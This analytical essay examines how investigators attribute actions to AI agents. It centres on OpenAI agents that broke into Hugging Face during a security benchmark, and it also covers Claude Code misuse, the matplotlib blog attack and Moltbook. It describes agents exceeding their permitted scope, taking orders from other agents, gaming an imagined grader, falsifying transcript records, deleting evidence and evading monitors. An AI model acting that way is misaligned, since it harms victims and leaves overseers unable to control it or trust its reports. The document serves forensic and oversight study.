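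A larger set of traces went unnoticed until September. On 11 September, three people at a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched for more traces and found pieces of code stored behind public short links. One reassembled script scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another piece referred to an internal OpenAI server. With several colleagues, they rebuilt more than 80,000 such items and published them on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They reported that the agents had also tried to delete evidence of their actions.

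Hugging Face confirmed that the items matched its evidence and said they duplicated material it already held. But it had not known about this list of links, which had been publicly available for more than two months. The authors call their dataset preliminary. They removed credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems, and withheld everything they had not decoded, so outsiders cannot check the whole dataset.

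Traces like these are useful to an inquiry because the operator does not control them. If C deleted its logs, copies on a foreign link service might survive. The traces are weaker as proof of who the operator was, because a forger can write the name of someone else's server into a script. In this case, readers could trust the reference because OpenAI had confessed two months earlier and Hugging Face vouched for the match.

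### Connecting the victim's evidence to the operator's

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats the intrusion as an example of a general problem. A victim can see what an agent does and which accounts and network addresses it uses, but cannot see the logs that link each request to a customer's account. The vendor, the company that hosts the model behind the agent, has those logs but cannot tell from a complaint which of its many simultaneous sessions caused the harm. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary detective work can match an agent to a customer in a single incident, but they expect agents to cause too many incidents to investigate this way.

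Their solution is to have the agent carry a marker, which they call a canary, into the vendor's logs:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, secretly chooses some distinctive content and puts it where the agent will read it, for example in a message, a web page or a file.
2. It notes when the agent read the content, then sends the markers and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
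3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The authority does not see the contents of anyone else's sessions.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that contain enough markers. It can warn or suspend the account holder, or give the result to investigators.

The simplest marker is a unique reference code. When the operator did not filter what the agent read, the researchers recovered every code they had planted in conversations and hacking exercises. Some codes disappeared when other software summarised a web page before passing it to the model. An operator who expects a trace can also remove anything that looks like a code.

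For these operators, the researchers use markers that depend on meaning, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a message or the layout of a page. A single marker is weak evidence, since many callers are angry. The authority therefore picks several at random from a longer list, and the vendor reports a match only if it finds most of them in one session. An operator can try to rewrite everything the agent reads, but this may remove information the agent needs.

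Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent attempting 15 hacking exercises. The table gives results with five markers. The vendor had to find three of them in a conversation and four in the other settings. In the "targeted rewriting" column, the operator knew the full list of possible markers but not which ones the authority had chosen.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
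|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting made most of the searches in conversations fail, but with nine markers the researchers still found 84.7 per cent. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages.

The false matches are a bigger obstacle to using the method as evidence. If 100,000 sessions like those in the hacking exercises were active during the window, a rate of 3.6 per cent would produce 3,600 wrong matches alongside the right one. That rate is uncertain because it comes from only 150 sessions. A stricter rule, which required the vendor to find all five markers on a web page, cut false matches to 2.0 per cent, but the vendor then found only 86.3 per cent of the marked pages. The marked web pages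 and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the markers look easier to detect than they are. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a list of candidates for someone to review, and want vendors and authorities to set the threshold according to the harm a false match would do. For a decision about war, that threshold would have to be extremely high.

Hugging Face might have benefited from a simple version of this method. It detected the agents while they were still reading its files, so it could have planted a code for them to read. It might not have needed to, because any long text that is unique within the period can serve as a marker, including a line from a private file the agents had already opened. The match of 20 July worked in much the same way: Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same credentials in their records. But because the agents belonged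 to OpenAI's own researchers, a search limited to customer accounts would have missed them.

The researchers exclude two situations from their method. If an operator runs a model on its own machines, no vendor has logs to search. If a vendor is colluding with the operator, or an attacker has compromised it, its answer is unreliable. In the example of the forged order, C's intelligence service would probably run its own copy of a model or use a domestic company it could pressure, and in either case A would learn nothing from the search.

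### The same delay in a military crisis

Hugging Face learned whose agents they were about nine days after detecting them, while A's ministers in the example have one night. Hugging Face also had advantages that A would lack. The operator was one of its customers, came forward with the matching evidence, and then admitted responsibility within a day.

Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese, from a Chinese company. Nothing that Hugging Face published on 16 July ruled out that origin. Finding that the agents ran on a Chinese model would not have shown whose they were either, since Hugging Face was using a Chinese model itself that week.

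The delay would also affect how governments treat denials. If American officials had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents were behind the intrusion, its managers could honestly have said they knew of no involvement. C's government might also sincerely deny responsibility, then find out three days later that it was wrong. A would have good reason to take the correction for a cover story, particularly if C added that the agent had acted alone.

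Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew who the operator was, by closing the entry points, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking the stolen credentials. On the night of the forged order, A's government could also take precautions before it knew who was responsible. It could stop relying on the channel that delivered the message, look for confirmation from other sources and move its aircraft out of reach.

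## The Hugging Face intrusion: what the transcripts show about who decided

On 21 July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had wanted them to. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to pass a security test. But like C's government in the example of the forged order, OpenAI ran the agents, held the transcripts and had the most to lose from the findings. The main outside check on its account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, worked on it with Redwood Research.

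### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on the inquiry on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days and ended up spending six there, over three visits. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part?
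2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and, at OpenAI's request, how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation.

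The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised on one of OpenAI's internal servers, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators therefore had both the agents' transcripts and the messages on the board.

OpenAI first gave them about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and a copy of all 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, so the whole collection came to just over 70,000 messages and files.

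To find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked messages from the board at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then searched for every transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, and supplied 1,196, some of which the investigators already had. With about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators repeated the test on 100 messages and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more.

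An inquiry into C's agent could use the same test. If C withheld a transcript, some messages would have no author among the transcripts it provided. C could remove those messages too, but other agents' replies to them might remain.

The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had managed to falsify some of the records.

### Whether a person gave the order

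METR found that all or nearly all of the agents had begun with a task from ExploitGym, the security benchmark. Each had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Their instructions were to use only that flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail.

The investigators could also trace the idea of using Hugging Face accounts to 9 July, when an agent noticed a restricted dataset on the site that looked useful and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. The next morning another agent took up the request, found working credentials that people had left exposed online, and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and hundreds of other agents joined in. In METR's account of these steps, every request came from an agent.

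The agents' reasoning text shows that many knew they had no permission. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question.

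Some of the evidence does not depend on what the agents wrote about themselves. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. If someone at OpenAI had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, there would be no obvious reason for agents with these tasks to dominate the discussion.

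The agents' main purpose also makes a human planner unlikely. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. They held the flags back because they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. But OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Someone at OpenAI who knew how it graded the test would have had no reason to send agents to another company to learn this.

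This evidence counts strongly against an order from OpenAI and against an error with no aim behind it, but it is less conclusive about outside interference. The tracing test makes it unlikely that an outsider was running the board, since 99 of the 100 sampled messages apparently came from OpenAI's agents or their scripts. But there were about 63,000 messages, not counting the files, and a sample of 100 could easily miss a few planted by an intruder.

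Investigators had the least evidence on whether the agents had a backdoor or some other planted behaviour. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. METR's understanding is that nobody built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model from the published report, so readers have to rely largely on OpenAI and METR on this question.

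### Agents that took orders from other agents

Many agents were following instructions from other agents. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that could make the volunteers fail their own tasks, and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer reasoned that it "should obey [the] collective".

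METR notes that agents may have taken such messages for legitimate instructions. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI's report confirms that the company trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. In training, agents normally communicated through an official tool, but some learned to improvise other channels, and training then reinforced this behavior.

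So an agent that joined late may have been obeying the wrong party more than acting on its own idea. But obedience doesn't explain where the first request came from. Investigators have to trace the assignments back to see whether a person made the first one before they can decide whether an act was an agent's own initiative, in the sense used here. METR traced the search for Hugging Face credentials back to an agent that was trying to complete its own task.

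Agents could also refuse. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered using its access to an email account to ask a researcher for a restricted dataset. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the plan when a different agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Refusals were rare, however. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

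This complicates the case of the forged order. If C's agent took assignments from other agents, an official could join their channel under an invented name and suggest the forgery. The transcript of the agent that wrote the message would then show it accepting work from what appeared to be another agent, much as OpenAI's agents accepted work from each other. On OpenAI's board, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them published keys that day and sent 429 signed messages. Such signatures can show that the same party wrote two messages, but not whether that party is an AI or a person. Investigators would need the transcript behind each name, and a name without a transcript would be suspicious.

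OpenAI's training and test settings also influenced the agents' behaviour, although OpenAI didn't order the attack. Its report describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. In later experiments, a model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products.

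OpenAI's staff may not have intended any of this, but they had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, as the previous section described. OpenAI concluded that alignment, making a model's aims match its makers', had failed as much as security had. An inquiry could reasonably find both that the agents acted on their own initiative and that the operator was careless. So C's government could not escape blame just by proving that nobody ordered the forgery.

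### Falsified records and missing activity

The investigators found that agents had falsified some of the recorded commands or results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. A transcript might show a command that never ran, or a result that the command had not produced. In one case an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

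All the falsified records METR found were small, obvious tests. METR found no sign that an agent had used the technique to hide a larger operation, but it could not rule this out, because a better falsification would be harder to detect. Its automated search also missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, so the true share is probably higher than 7 per cent.

The agents were trying to fool a grader they imagined, and at least a fifth of them expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They did not seem interested in altering their chain of thought, and a dedicated search found no evidence that they had manipulated it to fool the grader. This helped the investigators a great deal, because they could often find an agent's plan to falsify a record close to the falsified record. The investigators are still unsure why the agents left their reasoning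 alone, and another agent might alter its own.

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but METR found altered results in what it understood to be the real transcripts. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log or if OpenAI was describing a different set of attempts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

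The investigators estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server that hosted an earlier board. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between.

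The investigators also could not query the research model or run it again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. That was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would still attack under different instructions.

The most uncomfortable weakness is that the three people reviewing the transcripts gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not get through the transcripts themselves in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

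Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't plainly call this deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

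They checked samples by hand, so the basic findings are more reliable than the percentages. A reader can assess a quoted passage in which an agent calls the attack out of scope, but the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends much more on Sol having searched honestly and well. A government weighing a decision about war would do better to repeat the analysis with a model from another developer and compare the results.

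### OpenAI's control over the inquiry

The terms of access are open to objection because OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates, supplied the evidence and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty publicly, and they had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis and tone in response.

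METR acknowledges that the arrangement influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, because it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. It stands by its substantive conclusions and states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to them.

There are good reasons to believe this. The report includes findings that OpenAI probably didn't want published, such as the falsified records and the agents' awareness that they were exceeding their instructions. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after they complained of gaps, and said the transcripts it gave them were unredacted.

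Even so, the exclusions limit what the investigation can show about who decided. The investigators could not examine why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue after earlier incidents, or what they had expected to happen. METR interviewed nine researchers, but mainly about the agents and the data. OpenAI's report shows that one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access around 26 May. An inquiry would need the staff's messages as well as the agents' transcripts to rule out a tacit decision to ignore such behaviour.

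The inquiry took four weeks from agreement to publication with the operator's cooperation. The investigators had a partial draft by 1 August but could not yet draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete their evidence was.

### What a chain of thought can prove about motive

The reasoning text in the transcripts shows that many of OpenAI's models understood they were not supposed to do what they were doing. This corrected earlier guesses about what the agents knew and wanted. In late July, for example, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work to be cheating.

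METR also disagreed with OpenAI and Hugging Face about the motive. Both had said the agents were looking for answers to the test. The investigators had Sol sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
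| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that the main motive was the grader for around 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. METR did not check these labels in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent would open the same private datasets for either reason, so Hugging Face's logs could not have shown which motive an agent had.

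In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how far such text reflects the process that produces a model's answer. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. They found that a model can act on something it never mentions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

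Simple hints are a hard test, though, because a model can use one without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) tested models with hints too complicated to use that way, and the models' reasoning almost always revealed that they had used them. A campaign that lasts several days is more like the complicated hints, because an agent has to compare options, remember what failed and plan its next step, and it does much of this in text.

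Training can make a model's chain of thought a less reliable record of its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped expressing the intention but continued to cheat. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which is one reason to give the July transcripts more weight. An investigator examining C's agent would need to know whether C had also avoided such training.

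The circumstances in which the agents wrote also make the July evidence more credible. Alfred Naujocks described the Gleiwitz raid six years later, as a prisoner with a reason to say he had been following orders. OpenAI's agents wrote down their reasons before or during the act and often admitted that they were breaking the rules. At least some of them seem to have assumed that the grader would not read their thoughts. Their later actions also matched their plans.

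An agent's failure to mention something is much weaker evidence than a mention. If it never mentions an order, there may have been no order, or it may have had no need to repeat one. The finding that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face therefore rests more on their prompts and the traced requests than on the lack of any mention of an order in their reasoning. The same applies to other things the investigators didn't find. For example, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

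An agent that forged a military order would probably be less candid in its transcripts. The July agents were mostly trying to get past automated checks, and METR found only weak and rare examples of them reasoning about how to deceive people, such as choosing a stolen account because it looked well established. A forger has to think about human readers from the start, and a capable one might expect investigators to read its reasoning too.

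Reasoning text is also becoming harder to use. The July agents wrote in clipped fragments, and METR could not always tell what they meant. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, is harder to monitor. If nobody could read a model's reasoning, as with U3 in Clymer's story, investigators would have to rely on the model's instructions, its actions and an examination of its weights.

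Where the text is readable, an operator can read it before any inquiry begins. OpenAI says its current monitoring of chains of thought, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's reconstruction, made after it knew what to look for. But a day's warning would be very valuable in the example of the forged order, if C was monitoring its agent and was willing to tell A.

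### Keeping logs that others can trust

A log is better evidence if the agent cannot alter it. Many of OpenAI's agents edited log files inside their own working environments. The edits did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately, as several agents correctly guessed.

The transcripts contain falsified tool records because the agents interfered with commands and results before the system recorded them. Investigators could check a transcript against a second record of the same event from a different machine. A command sent to Hugging Face, for example, could leave traces both in the agent's transcript and on Hugging Face's systems, although an agent that had broken into those systems might have altered the second record too.

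A log should also be append-only, meaning that the system can add entries but can't change or delete them. OpenAI's transcripts didn't meet this standard, because they could lose their most recent entries when an agent's working environment crashed and restarted. The agent lost its memory of those entries as well. One agent later found messages on the board that it did not remember sending. The investigators could see the gap because the messages had survived elsewhere. They estimate that such restarts erased 3 to 4 per cent of the record of what the agents did after finding the board. Some agents tried to cause restarts to erase evidence, but METR found no case in which this had worked by 13 July.

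The message board was less secure, because agents had gained administrator access to the machines that hosted it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no case where they succeeded, and it thinks major alterations are unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from the days just before the copy, so it could not check whether agents had used their new access to change anything.

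The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators had to look for places where an agent had happened to see the time, such as in a reply from a website, and estimate the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. In the example of the forged order, an error that large could lead investigators to think that the agent forged the message before an official contacted it, when in fact the agent did so afterwards.

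Finally, someone other than the operator should have a copy of the log, or at least a way to detect changes to it. A standard method is to give each entry a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Each hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The operator regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party. If the operator later produces the log, the outside party can recompute the hashes and see whether anyone has rewritten it.

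C's government might accept this more readily than handing over the transcripts, because a hash does not reveal what the log contains. The hash would prove only that nobody had changed the entries since C deposited it. C could still leave an agent out of the log or refuse to give investigators the log. C would also have to start depositing hashes before the crisis, because one deposited after the airfields were bombed would not show whether C had already changed the log.

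## Three deceptions by AI agents, and how far a person was behind each

METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and could ask OpenAI for more. Investigators of another agent may have only what its operator kept or chose to publish. In 2025 hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In February 2026 an agent with an anonymous operator published an attack on a volunteer programmer. That July, agents that a British government institute was testing tried to deceive a real software developer. People directed the hacking, nobody seems to have asked for the deception in the British tests, and the attack on the programmer falls somewhere in between.

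### Sorting an agent's actions by who started them

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, offer a way to sort such cases. They studied OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a user's files, messages and online accounts and lets it work around the clock. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it tasks, copied the disk after each one and compared the copies to see which files had changed. They then worked out which files could show who had started an action, and sorted actions into four classes. The forged attack order can illustrate them:

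- Instructed: C's officer tells the agent to forge the order.
- Derived from an ambiguous instruction: the officer tells the agent to make A distrust B, and the agent decides that this calls for a forgery.
- Started by the agent: the officer asks only for a daily summary of B's radio traffic, and the agent forges the order anyway.
- Indeterminate: the surviving records do not allow a choice.

The evidence consists mostly of ordinary files on the operator's machine.

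| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | The user's messages, the model's reasoning text, and each action with its result | In a helper agent's transcript, a message labelled as the user's may come from the main agent |
| Scheduled tasks and their run history | Actions with no user message just before them | The user may have asked for the schedule weeks earlier |
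| Personality and memory files | Standing instructions, and what the agent had learned | Both the user and the agent can edit them |
| Settings and their backups | Which model the agent used and what it had permission to do | Backups give only an approximate picture of an earlier date |
| Register of helper agents | Which tasks the agent handed on | Entries may disappear after an hour |
| Runtime logs | A second record of actions; one that is missing from the transcript suggests tampering | OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours |

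Even a complete set of files has gaps. For models such as Claude and Gemini, the transcript contains only the summary of the reasoning that the developer chose to return. OpenClaw does not save the exact text the model was given when it acted. Running the agent again may not fill these gaps, because the same request can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent might schedule a task or edit a file of standing instructions.

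Investigators would still have to rule out a hijacking or a backdoor before concluding that the agent took an action in the third class on its own initiative.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign and closing accounts. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and published its findings in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

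Anthropic based this estimate on the pattern of activity and the speed and number of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to a person. This is good evidence that nobody was typing each command. But the estimate measures the amount of work done, and a person can make the decisive choice in very little time.

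People made the decisive choices. They picked the targets, authorised the use of stolen credentials and chose which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for only two to ten minutes, but the person approved the attack in that time. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale the campaign counts as instructed, although Claude worked out many of the steps from broad orders.

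The hackers also lied to Claude. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they split the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude's transcripts could contain reasoning about what it took to be an authorised test. If C's officers told their agent to write a specimen order for an exercise, its reasoning would show no wish to deceive either. An investigator with only that text could mistake a state's plot for an error. Anthropic was better placed because it ran the model and could look at the tasks together.

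In its progress reports, Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, and an investigator would have to as well.

Anthropic gave much less evidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, though it made this attribution with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) noted. Its report describes a well-resourced and professionally coordinated operation, with targets that would interest a spy and signs that the hackers passed their access on to other teams. Several governments would fit that description. The hackers relied mostly on open-source tools, which many groups use, so their software offered few clues. Anthropic did not name the victims, explain what connected the accounts to China, or publish technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other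 companies could search for in their own logs.

Security researchers objected that without such indicators nobody could check the story or use it to protect themselves. Some also doubted that the AI had done as much of the work as claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get these models to do what nobody else could. Chinese officials rejected the accusation and said their government opposed hacking.

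Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold evidence back, such as protecting victims or its detection methods. Still, its claims about what the hackers did deserve more confidence than its claim that they worked for a state. Anthropic could read the hackers' prompts directly, but it needed other evidence to learn who employed them, and it has shown none. If C's agent ran on a commercial model, the vendor could have good evidence of whether a person had asked for the forgery but little evidence of whether that person worked for C's government.

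### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice.

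Early reports assumed that the AI had decided to do this. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* described a bot retaliating. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the account seemed to be running on OpenClaw and judged it autonomous enough to have responded to the rejection by itself.

Readers soon asked whether a person had told it to. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh described two possibilities. Someone might have asked for the attack, or written a policy of retaliation into SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality. Or the agent might have come up with the idea on its own, perhaps after rewriting that file, which OpenClaw invites it to do. Shambaugh thought the difference mattered little, since both possibilities made targeted harassment easy. That is fair for the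 person under attack, but investigators need to know which one happened.

With a reader's help, Shambaugh then used the account's public activity to establish that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning, and had published the post eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was running by itself, but he still could not tell whether its operator had directed the attack. The operator could have done so with a single message in those first eight hours. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

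The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator called the project a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described telling the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work and set its own reminders for almost everything. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only to act more professionally. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a "not" is missing.

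The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file included instructions to have strong opinions, to push back, not to let people or AIs bully the agent, and not to be an asshole, but no instruction to attack anyone.

Shambaugh then estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had written and published the post without the operator's direction or approval. He gave 20 per cent to the operator having ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent to a person having written it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, while pretending to be an agent. The speed of the writing, its invented facts and its style make it likely that a model produced the text, but they do not show who wanted it written. His evidence that the agent had acted on its own was its later apology, the lack of further attacks, its comments that guidance came only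 afterwards, and a statement from an operator whom nobody could identify. Against this, the operator had left the agent running for six days after the post and did not explain why.

How far a person was behind the post depends largely on who wrote the line "Don't stand down" in SOUL.md. If the operator wrote it, the post looks like the agent's interpretation of a careless standing order. If the agent added it, the agent acted more on its own initiative. The operator did not know when the line had appeared. Some other lines in the file have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, and some read like a model's work.

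Gruber and Hilgert's study shows that OpenClaw's transcripts record the edits an agent makes with its own tools, but not those a user makes directly. If a complete set of transcripts had shown no edits by the agent, that would have pointed to the operator. But the transcripts were on the operator's machine, which the operator was deleting, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single vendor had seen the whole exchange.

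An inquiry would have to classify the attack as indeterminate, even if it found Shambaugh's 75 per cent estimate reasonable. If the operator's account is true, "derived from an ambiguous instruction" fits best, because a person had told the agent to blog about its work and to answer critics without asking first. The AI Incident Database's entry (2026) states that the agent "allegedly" published the post, and the public evidence supports no stronger claim.

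### People posing as agents

Shambaugh included the possibility that a person was pretending to be an AI, citing an estimate that people posing as bots were behind 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only. Within days of the forum's opening on 28 January 2026, its agents seemed to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete, and screenshots spread around the world.

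People could pose as agents on the forum. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the news site 404 Media found a security hole that let anyone post as any agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

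The 54 per cent figure comes from Li, who made a weaker claim than the one Shambaugh repeated. Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from agents that a person was prompting by looking at when they posted. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a fixed cycle, every four hours or more, while a person may prompt one at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but scores about 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

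Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and the rest as in between. None of the six most famous phenomena, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. But these figures do not show how many people were posing as agents, because a person who prompts a real agent to write a manifesto influences it without impersonating it.

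Timing is also an uncertain guide. An agent that wakes every four hours but often posts nothing will have irregular gaps between posts, and a person can schedule posts at regular intervals. Li found no significant link between timing and either the content of the posts or the profiles of the agents' owners. The main evidence that timing can reveal human involvement comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, far more than usual. People may have been working those accounts by hand, but the result would be the same if the owners had watched their agents more closely and logged them in sooner.

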